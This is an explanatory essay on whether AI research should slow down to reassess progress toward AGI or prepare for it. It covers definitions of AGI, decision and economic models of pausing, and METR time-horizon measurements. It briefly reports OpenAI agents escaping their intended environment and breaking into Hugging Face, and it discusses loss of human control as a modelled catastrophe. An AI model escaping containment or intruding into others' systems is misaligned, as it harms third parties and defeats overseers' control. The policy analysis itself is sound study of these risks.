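# Should AI research slow down to reassess progress toward AGI, or should the world prepare for its arrival?

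## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Definitions differ, as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out in an overview of the term, but several AI companies have said they intend to build it. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia both said, more or less, that AGI was here. Many researchers disagree. Governments, companies and funders have to make decisions before this dispute is settled. Broadly, they can slow the research down and examine how far it has come, or they can prepare now in case AGI arrives suddenly.

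A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A pause, which an open letter demanded in 2023, is a temporary stop to work that makes frontier models more capable. Pacing, which some laboratory staff called for in 2026, limits how fast those capabilities advance but doesn't stop the work. Reassessment means examining how far research has advanced before making a decision that depends on the answer. Preparedness means the safeguards, institutions, laws and safety research in place before AGI arrives.

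A finance ministry's budget for AI readiness this year should depend heavily on when it expects AGI to arrive. The money would pay for people who can test frontier models, defences against AI-run cyberattacks, plans to support workers who lose their jobs, and safety research. If AGI is twenty years away, the ministry can fund doctoral places and wait for the graduates. If it is two years away, the graduates will come too late, and the ministry has to hire experienced people from AI companies at something like company salaries. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Hassabis, who founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, had narrowed his forecast to two to three years.

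### How developers make a frontier model, and what one can do

The ways to slow AI research depend on how developers make models. A model starts as an enormous set of random numbers. In pretraining, software adjusts those numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next word across a vast body of text, which also teaches it grammar and a good deal about the world. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or proving a theorem, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Some of this later training aims at alignment, which means getting a model to act as people intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's September 2026 model, lists pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment as the research behind the model. All of this training requires computing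 power, meaning very large numbers of specialised chips. Engineers then put the model inside a harness, software that can give it tools and carry its notes from one step to the next. A government could restrict the chips and a company could delay a training run, but engineers could still get more out of an existing model by improving its harness.

As of December 2026, AI results are impressive but uneven. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra's scores as 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use), and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions). A stronger, unreleased OpenAI model produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI also said that it had built an "automated research intern", so AI is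 starting to help make better AI. Control of AI systems has not kept up with their capabilities. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes how OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment in summer 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after which OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development.

### Two reasons for slowing down

"Slowing down" can mean lowering the general speed of progress, moving effort from riskier work to other work, or halting some kinds of work until people can be confident that it is safe (Grace, 2022, *Let's think about slowing down AI*). People who want any of these tend to give one of two reasons, often without distinguishing between the two.

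One reason to slow down is to find out where research stands. OpenAI revised five of its published figures after it launched Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Anyone about to commit public money based on such figures has good reason to check them first.

The other reason to slow down is to allow time to develop protections. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Axios quotes both.

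A person can accept either reason and reject the other. If protections are behind, as Pachocki worries, they are behind whether AGI is one year away or five, so that worry does not depend on a careful estimate of the distance to AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. Someone with similar doubts might instead welcome a thorough reassessment, because they expect it to show that claims about AGI are exaggerated, but see no emergency that calls for extra time.

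The purpose of a slowdown determines when it should end. If the purpose is to find out how close AGI is, work should resume once examiners have their answer, even without new safeguards, whereas a slowdown meant to buy time should last until the safeguards are good enough, even if nobody can say how close AGI is. The first kind is pointless if examiners could have learned the same things while research went on, which seems likely for a lot of testing. The second is pointless if people waste the time, or if safety research needs the very models that the slowdown prevents. On that last point, OpenAI writes in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. This is a real objection to a long halt, but it has less force against pacing, under which researchers would still get stronger models to study, only later.

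### Two ways of being wrong

Decision-makers can err by acting on progress that turns out to be overstated or by failing to prepare for real progress.

| | AGI is near | Progress is overstated |
|---|---|---|
| **They act as if AGI is near** | Protections are ready, or at least under way | Wasted money, benefits lost to delay, lost credibility |
| **They act as if AGI is far off** | No tested safeguards, suitable laws or trained staff when AGI arrives | Money and attention go to other needs, and research continues |

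The harm in the top right cell depends on what the decision-makers did. A ministry that hired model testers it did not need has wasted some salaries, though the testers probably found other work. A government that halted frontier research has delayed whatever medicines and inventions that research would have produced. Grace notes that for someone who expects advanced AI to make lives much longer, even a short delay can look like a death sentence for people alive now. Lost credibility is harder to measure. Officials who warned of AGI in 2028 and were wrong will find it harder to persuade people in 2032, when they might be right.

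The main difficulty in the bottom left cell is that money cannot quickly repair the mistake. A parliament can vote funds in a week, but building an agency with competent staff, legal powers and tested procedures takes much longer. Which error is worse also depends on how likely each one is and how much harm AGI would do without protections.

### Where slowing and preparing help each other, and where they compete

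Slowing and preparing can work together. A pause gives people more time to write laws and build safeguards. Preparation makes slowing more feasible, because a government cannot enforce a limit on training unless it has staff who can tell whether a company is complying. Some rules do both, such as one that halts a kind of work until its developers can show that it is safe.

They do draw on some of the same resources, though:

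- Researchers. Few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, and the same people could be designing safeguards.
- Computing power. Safety experiments and evaluations run on the same chips as capability research, so a blunt cap on chips would hold back both.
- Political attention. Legislators take up only so many AI proposals, and a pause is a hard one to sell. "We can't pause," the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026, because "the Chinese won't pause". A bill to train emergency planners does not run into that objection.
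- Time. If a ministry postpones its preparations until a reassessment is complete, the months spent on the reassessment come out of the months available for preparing.

Grace built a simple model of how a cautious AI developer might divide its effort between safety and capabilities when a rival puts everything into capabilities. In the model, unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking the world into something mediocre. If the cautious developer puts all its effort into safety, its chance of finishing first falls from 50% to zero, but half of the benefit of its safety work carries over to the rival. On these numbers, it does better to work only on safety, because getting the rival halfway to a safe system is worth more than a chance of beating it with an unsafe one. Grace made the numbers up and says the answer is sensitive to them. Still, the example illustrates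 that a competitor's speed doesn't automatically settle how a developer should divide its own effort.

### How close AGI is depends on what the word means

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", so the evidence has to come from actual jobs. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected in Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the threshold could move without any change in the AI. According to The Decoder, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that the systems generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors, which would make the arrival of AGI depend partly on sales.

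*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten areas, taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, and gives each equal weight in a score out of 100%. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with GPT-5 getting full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Those scores are now out of date, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that their measure does not directly predict automation. A system could reach 100% and still lack the specialised know-how that many jobs require.

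A third definition is based on learning. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles and games, counts a system as AGI if it can learn anything a person can, just as efficiently. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in its latest set of games. It calls this a major milestone but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games are far more closed and predictable than the real world.

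Within a few weeks in autumn 2026, different experts placed AGI in the past, the present and the future. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, since they could do things nobody had trained them to do. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of Astra, "I do think we're there." Hassabis, whose definition of AGI requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, still said it was two to three years away. They disagree partly about the facts, but a good part of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means.

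Differences between definitions of AGI, which long seemed harmless, now affect actual commitments. OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before OpenAI did. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Two honest people with different definitions could disagree about whether that condition has already been met. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, observes that the choice of definition might not have mattered much in practice if AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a preschooler to that of a PhD graduate. But progress has been uneven, as GPT-5's scores of ten in mathematics and zero in memory show.

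### Whether AGI should be the goal at all

Some researchers conclude that the field should stop treating AGI as its goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. People use the word as though they agreed on its meaning. The vague target leads to bad science because nobody can say which results would count against a claim. Researchers present goals as purely technical when the goals rest on political or ethical choices. Incentives and luck lead researchers to adopt goals that lack merit, such as top benchmark scores. Developers who promise a general tool can put off deciding what it is for. People outside the field, including experts in other disciplines, get little say. The paper proposes setting specific goals, pursuing many of them, and involving more people in choosing them.

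The best reply accepts most of this diagnosis and proposes better measurement. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) argues that people both underestimate and overhype AI, and policymakers struggle to respond, because there is no clear yardstick. It proposes testing systems on ten cognitive faculties, with private questions and independent checks, and comparing the results with those of a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Even with these tests, people would still have to choose the threshold for AGI. Beating the median adult on all ten faculties is a much lower bar than beating 99% of adults on all ten, and no experiment can determine which should count as AGI.

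Blili-Hamelin and colleagues anticipate this kind of reply and concede that better accounts of AGI might avoid some of the traps. But they argue that the word carries so much cultural baggage that it will feed hype however carefully anyone defines it, and that a single unifying goal crowds out others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a further doubt by treating AGI as what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept. Such a concept mixes description with praise, so competent people keep disagreeing about it whatever the evidence.

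These are strong arguments against AGI as a goal, but they seem weaker against using it as a measure, since one can compare AI with people without wanting to build a machine that outperforms them at everything. The finance ministry can avoid the term for most purposes. To plan for unemployment, it needs to know which jobs AI can do and at what cost, and to plan for cyberattacks, it needs to know which computer systems AI can break into. A model could be dangerous because of its hacking ability without meeting any of the definitions above.

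The critique also bears on the pace of research. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that computing power, most of which might otherwise go into pursuing AGI, could be spread more evenly across other goals. That would probably slow the development of frontier models, and it can count as slowing down in Grace's sense. Someone could support it because they think the computing power has better uses, without wanting a reassessment or more time for safeguards.

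## Decision models of when slowing down to learn is worth it

A ministry that doesn't know how close AGI is can prepare now or gather evidence before deciding. The value of information is how much better the ministry can expect its decision to turn out if it gathers the evidence first. The drawbacks of gathering evidence, including whatever society loses while research waits, can outweigh that value.

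### A worked example

Suppose the finance ministry puts the probability that AGI is near at 0.3. If AGI is near, being unprepared would cost $100 billion. Preparing costs $20 billion and removes the loss. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.3 × $100 billion = $30 billion, which is more than the cost of preparing, so the ministry should prepare.

Now give the ministry the option of a reassessment that is right 80% of the time, whether AGI is near or not.

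- With probability 0.38, the examiners report that AGI is near (0.24 correctly and 0.14 as a false alarm). The probability that it really is near rises to 63%, and the ministry prepares.
- With probability 0.62, they report that AGI is far off. The probability that it is near falls to just under 10%, so doing nothing has an expected cost of just under 10. That is less than 20, and the ministry doesn't prepare.

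The ministry pays 20 with probability 0.38, for an expected cost of 7.6. There is also a 0.06 probability that AGI is near and the examiners miss it, in which case the ministry loses 100. This adds 6 to the expected cost. The total has fallen from 20 to 13.6, so the reassessment is worth at most 6.4. If the delay costs more than that, the ministry should skip the reassessment and prepare straight away.

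If preparing cost only 5, the reassessment would be worth nothing. Even after a report that AGI is far off, the expected loss from not preparing would be almost 10, so the ministry would prepare whatever the examiners said. The reassessment would also be worth nothing if preparing cost more than about 63, because the ministry would then never prepare, even after an alarming report. Evidence is most valuable when the two options look about equally good without it, which in this example happens at a preparation cost of 30.

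The value of a reassessment also differs from the value of halting research during it. Suppose the examiners could do equally good work while research continued, but that, if AGI is near, it has a 10% chance of arriving before they finish and catching the ministry unprepared. If preparation again costs 20, the expected cost rises from 13.6 to about 15.5. A halt would prevent this increase, so it is worth only about 1.9.

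This example has one round of learning and treats the accuracy of the reassessment as fixed. Economists have built models in which people learn gradually and the way they learn affects how fast they should go.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

People can learn about a technology by waiting while researchers study it, or by doing, as they build and use more of it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns only by waiting. Each sector of their model economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back.

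Each year without a disaster makes it somewhat less likely that the technology is disastrous. In their numerical example, that probability starts at 20%, and if the technology is disastrous, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. The best plan is to let the sectors with the least potential for damage switch first while the others wait. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

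In the model, faster improvement in a technology favours slower adoption when a disaster would do more damage in a sector than the technology produces there. This is because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, while a short delay takes away only a small part of a very large future benefit. When the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement favours faster adoption.

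The model supports slowing the use of AI more than slowing research, because the technology in it improves at the same rate however few sectors adopt AI. Rules on use can still affect research. Gans (2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law.

Gans reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about adoption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If regulators learn about harms only from real use, adopting AI faster is generally better because it brings harms to light and lets regulators react. The case for faster adoption is stronger if regulators can reverse it.

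Chatbots in schools show why both assumptions are plausible. Acemoglu and Lensman note that they may be impossible to withdraw, even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. But it is hard to see how anybody would discover that harm without putting chatbots in at least some schools. The obvious compromise is a trial in a few places, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that learning through use might justify such experiments. For some dangers, such as a model's ability to break into computers, testers can learn a good deal before release, so neither a long wait nor wide use is necessary.

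### Speed limits that change with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) puts both kinds of learning into one model. In each period, an AI firm decides how far to scale up a technology by developing or deploying more of it. The firm can stay at the current scale but can't go back down. The technology is either good for society, in which case more is better, or bad, in which case more is worse, and nobody knows which at the start. The firm bears less of the harm than society does, or takes a larger share of the gains, so it is more willing to gamble.

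An adaptive speed limit is a cap on how far the firm may have scaled by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it were steering the technology itself, and decides how far to raise it as evidence comes in. Below the cap, the firm does as it likes and pays nothing. A pause is a special case in which the cap stays flat for a while.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this rule.

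1. *It gives the best worst-case guarantee.* The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned privately, or exactly how much the firm likes to gamble. One possibility is that the firm knows nothing extra, and then no rule can do better than the regulator choosing the path directly. So no rule can guarantee more than that. The harder part of the proof is to show that the speed limit always delivers at least that much. Roughly, if a firm that likes gambling more than society does chooses to go slower than the cap allows, it has seen something bad or expects to learn something worth waiting for. Society then gains from the slower path too.
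2. *It is the only such rule that a regulator would stick to.* Other rules can match the guarantee at the outset. But each of them leads to some situation in which the regulator would do better to replace it. For example, a regulator may lose its reason to enforce a threat once the technology has already spread. This proof assumes a finite number of technology levels.

The theorems depend on strong assumptions. The regulator must be able to see how far the firm has scaled and stop it at the cap, and the firm must know at least as much as the regulator. The model also rules out firms that are too cautious, which a cap can't help with. The theorems don't determine where the limit should be. If the regulator's own evidence favours scaling as fast as possible, the best speed limit may never restrict anyone.

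Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 pause letter looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems hadn't caused significant harm and people had learned a lot from scaling. They wrote this in the June 2, 2026 version of their paper, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. An adaptive limit is meant to respond to such incidents, although one incident doesn't determine how far to lower the limit.

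An extension of the model covers the other reason for slowing down, which is to gain time for protections. In the extension, a bad technology can become a good one as people develop safeguards, and this gets no easier as the technology scales up. Both theorems still hold. Estimating how much a month of delay improves safety would require a separate model of safety research.

### What a month of safety research buys

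*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control.

The central quantity is the hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A total of 1.39, for instance, gives 75%. The monthly hazard has two sources:

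- State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in operation. It builds up with every month that people run the model.
- Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how much capability the lab adds, however long that takes.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces both:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

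Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Because S accumulates, knowledge gained this month also makes every later model safer. In Gan's scenario, a month of safety research using 5% of the lab's computing power reduces all later hazard by 8.3%. Raising that share to 100% makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

Suppose first that the lab learns nothing from safety research and that its computing power is fixed. If it pauses for a year and then carries on as before, it still has to take the same steps to reach the final model, so the total step hazard is the same. But it spends an extra year running a model that carries some danger every month. If that danger is 0.5% a month, the pause adds 0.06 to the total hazard.

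If research does produce knowledge, the benefit of pausing for a month is the knowledge gained multiplied by all the hazard still ahead. This has to be weighed against the hazard the current model poses during that month. Early in Gan's scenario, a month's pause removes 0.117 from a total hazard of 1.39. By month 16 of an 18-month period, a pause does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and little time remains for new knowledge to reduce the hazard.

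### Why growing computing power changes the answer

Computing power grows in practice, and Gan assumes it doubles every six months. At that rate, a lab that pauses for a year restarts with four times as much, so it passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster than it would have without the pause. Spending less time at those levels reduces the state hazard.

Because of this, even a pause that teaches nothing can be worthwhile. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the very start adds 0.028 of hazard during the wait and removes 0.201 afterwards, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk. Pacing does worse than an early pause here. If safety research teaches nothing, a lab that holds capability research to a small constant share of its computing power spends longer at every capability level, including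 the most dangerous ones. Gan's example of such a rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 points.

The benefit from catching up depends on the debatable assumption that taking a step quickly is no more dangerous than taking it slowly. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, worries that going faster is more dangerous. It warns that computing power left unused during an international agreement could produce a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended. If rushing is dangerous in itself, the lab could lose everything it gained by waiting.

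Growing computing power also lets a delayed lab make the same progress with a smaller share of its computing power. Gan calls this the replay identity. If computing power grows at rate G, a lab that starts τ months late can follow its original path exactly, τ months behind, with only e^(−Gτ) of the share it would have needed. If computing power quadruples each year, a lab that would have used half of it on capability research can wait a year and make the same progress with an eighth. The rest is available for safety research or customers.

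Gan builds a two-phase policy on this. For 12 months, the lab puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development path a year late, with an eighth of its computing power on capability research and the rest on safety. The policy aims to cap the monthly hazard while limiting the delay to 12 months, about the time a rival would need to catch up.

The lab can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the lab has to halve it nearly six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes at least 2.9 months, so the lab needs at least about 17 months. It has 30, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can keep both promises. The two-phase policy needs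 at least 69%, its productivity bound. Between 57% and 69%, it is unknown whether another rule could keep both.

In the scenario, developing at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The two-phase policy reduces that risk to 8% at its productivity bound, but customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have had over five years. They receive nothing until month 30, so they lose all of the value over the first two years, and a company seems unlikely to agree to that voluntarily.

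These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments about quantities nobody has measured. The project supplied the 18 months, the 75% and the time a rival would need, and guessed that government risk limits would reduce the 75% to about 40%. Gan derived the productivity of safety research from that guess by assuming that the limits would do as much good as a 12-month pause at the start with computing power held constant. So the fall from 75% to 8% follows from one group's opinions and some modelling choices. The arithmetic linking productivity, time and the ceiling is sound whatever the numbers are, and is probably the more useful part of the paper.

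### Rivals and the clock on an agreement

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the model to two countries, with the follower six months behind the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because about 81% of its initial progress comes from the spread of the leader's ideas, and it has fewer of them left to absorb as the gap closes.

Suppose both countries agree to pause and the follower secretly breaks the agreement. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. A follower that cheats from the start needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After 12 months of honest pausing it would need 8.6 months, and after 24 months only 5.7. The visible gap between the two countries stays the same during the pause, but the longer the follower waits to cheat, the less time the leader has to notice and respond.

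Deterring a cheat therefore takes more and more monitoring, which eventually costs more than a country gains from the agreement. With Gan's chosen payoffs, this happens after 18.9 months. If the agreement also commits both countries to the same safety research, it can last 25.5 months, and if monitoring costs half as much, it can last 31.8 months. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. Gan picked the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates aren't forecasts. But the agreement becomes harder to sustain as long as chips accumulate and nothing else improves. Rivals that are closer to equal have even less time. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind catches up in 4.4 months.

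Growth in computing power makes it easier for an honest lab to replay its development, but it also lets a dishonest lab cheat faster. In this model, an agreement that froze the stock of chips would keep cheating from getting faster, but the honest lab would also lose the spare computing power that makes the replay easy.

It is less clear what one country should do if its rival won't agree to anything. In the scenario, if only the leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research during the pause, the worldwide risk falls from 80% to 29%. But that assumes the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes, perhaps because its AI protects everyone. If the follower's development stays dangerous until it finishes too, the pause only cuts the risk from 99% to 94%. A ceiling on the leader's monthly hazard can even increase the worldwide risk, which rises from 80% to 97% in the scenario.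 The ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's own models from 75% to 65%, but it slows the leader late in development, when models are most dangerous, and gives the follower's less protected models time to catch up.

### Bostrom on the cost of delay

Gan measures the harm of delay in lost services. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) treats deaths during the delay as the main harm. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are alive now.

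His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

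The 97% figure is the risk level at which average life expectancy stops rising, but a much lower risk can still be unacceptable. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them at once. When he allows for this aversion to risk, the best launch date moves later.

People can also launch later, after safety research has reduced the risk. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% per year before launch. As a rough rule, waiting another year is worthwhile if the year's research raises the chance of a safe launch by more than 2.5% of its current value. For example, cutting the risk from 20% to 18% raises the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 82%, which roughly breaks even. Launching at once is usually best when the risk starts low. When it starts higher, the best delay is typically a few years, unless the risk is very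 high and research makes slow progress.

The assumed death rate seems too high for short delays. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or around 0.8% of the world's population. The model's 2.5% is an average over people's remaining decades of life, and most of those deaths come late. At the actual rate, a year's delay would mean about a third as many deaths as the model assumes, and a cut in risk from 20% to about 19.4% would justify it.

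In many of Bostrom's cases, it is best to reach an AGI-level system quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have such a system to study, with very fast progress for weeks or months and good progress for perhaps another year. This approach also addresses OpenAI's point that safety researchers need access to the most capable models.

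Gan checked when such a late pause beats an early one. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results stay useful, pausing at the start is best. If research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of the earlier knowledge becomes useless along the way, the best time for a 12-month pause moves to month 9. Even then, the late pause cuts the risk only slightly more than an immediate one (48 points versus 45). A late pause also leaves the earlier steps less protected, and it requires people to stop when stopping is hardest.

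Bostrom adds safety tests to one version of the model. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, so one with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight times out of ten. The tests can identify a terrible system but can't easily distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They still help, because decision-makers can launch sooner after a run of passes and wait longer after failures. As in the ministry's case, the tests help only if people are willing to act on the results.

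Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. Work may move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes, or a temporary halt may become permanent. He doesn't assign probabilities to these outcomes, and he lists possible benefits too. For example, even a failed call for a pause might bring more money for safety research.

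The most serious objection is that Bostrom's model sets aside the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing. In his post introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he had planned to analyse this and that the best timing all things considered depends on factors he hasn't covered. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading fits the paper's advice to get to AGI quickly better than its advice to stop there.

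An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), weighs the danger of deploying AGI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. On this view, ordinary deaths during a delay matter much less than the chance that something else, such as a war or a pandemic, destroys civilisation first. If that chance were 0.1% a year (an illustrative figure), waiting a year would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk from AI by little more than 0.1 percentage points. Binder was still surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and noted that selfish people who want to survive should accept even more.

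### What the answer depends on

In almost all of these models, delay helps only because people learn something or build some protection in the meantime. The exception is Gan's early pause with growing computing power, which can help even if nobody learns anything. Acemoglu and Lensman, Koh and Sanguanmoo, and Bostrom all find that people should adjust their pace as evidence comes in, which a halt of fixed length doesn't allow.

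Acemoglu and Lensman disagree greatly with Bostrom about how long to wait. In their example, AI spreads over 40 to 60 years, while Bostrom's delays are mostly a few years or less. Part of the reason is that they model a household that lives forever, so waiting only postpones the benefits. In Bostrom's model, anyone who dies during the wait never receives them.

Other disagreements come down to quantities that nobody has measured well:

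| Unmeasured quantity | Slowing down looks better if | Slowing down looks worse if |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a reassessment | The result could change a costly decision | People would do the same thing whatever it found |
| How people discover harms | Time and laboratory tests reveal them | Only wide use reveals them |
| Productivity of safety research | A month removes much of the later hazard | A month removes very little |
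| Transfer of safety knowledge | Work on today's models protects stronger ones | It becomes useless, so it is better to pause later |
| Danger of moving fast | Fast steps are riskier, and labs don't rush after a pause | Labs make up for lost time with fast, risky steps |
| A rival's catch-up time | It is long, or inspectors can detect cheating early | It is short and cheating is easy to hide |

The productivity of safety research probably matters most. A regulator that must allow for research being only 69% as productive as Gan assumes needs the policy that gives up 13% of five-year services. If evidence ruled out anything below Gan's assumed value, the regulator could keep the same two promises with a version that gives up only 4.1%. Measuring how well safety research works may therefore be worth more than a better estimate of how close AGI is, and researchers could do much of this work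 without a halt.

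## Benchmarks and announced breakthroughs as measures of progress

Much of the existing evidence about progress in AI comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most of the rest consists of announcements that an AI has solved some problem for the first time. Officials tend to learn of both from headlines, so it helps to know how the results are produced.

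### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because it was unclear what ordinary benchmark scores meant in the real world. A score of 60% on a coding test means little to a finance minister, but most people have some idea of what a two-hour task is.

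METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. *Time people on each task.* METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where there are no reliable times, it mostly relies on experts' estimates.
2. *Have the model try each task several times.* Each attempt passes or fails.
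3. *Fit a curve* that relates the chance of success to the length of the task.
4. *Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.*

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is then half an hour.

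A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, though people often misread it as how long the AI works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the others.

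*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest figures on November 20. Public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth since 2024.

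### From 27 hours to a month of work

A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, so the horizon would have to double about 2.6 times from 27 hours to reach it. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, that would take about nine months, until around August 2027. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it would take about 18 months, until around May 2028. Kwa and colleagues expected AI to be capable of automating many month-long software tasks within five years, and at either rate the horizon would reach one month before those five years are up.

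The starting point is uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. If the human times are all wrong in the same direction, by about as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons move by a factor of 2.3. Applying that factor to the 27-hour figure gives:

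| True horizon in November 2026 | Months to 160 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months | Months to 160 hours if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (METR's figure is 2.3 times too high) | 14 | 26 |
| 27 hours | 9 | 18 |
| 62 hours (METR's figure is 2.3 times too low) | 5 | 10 |

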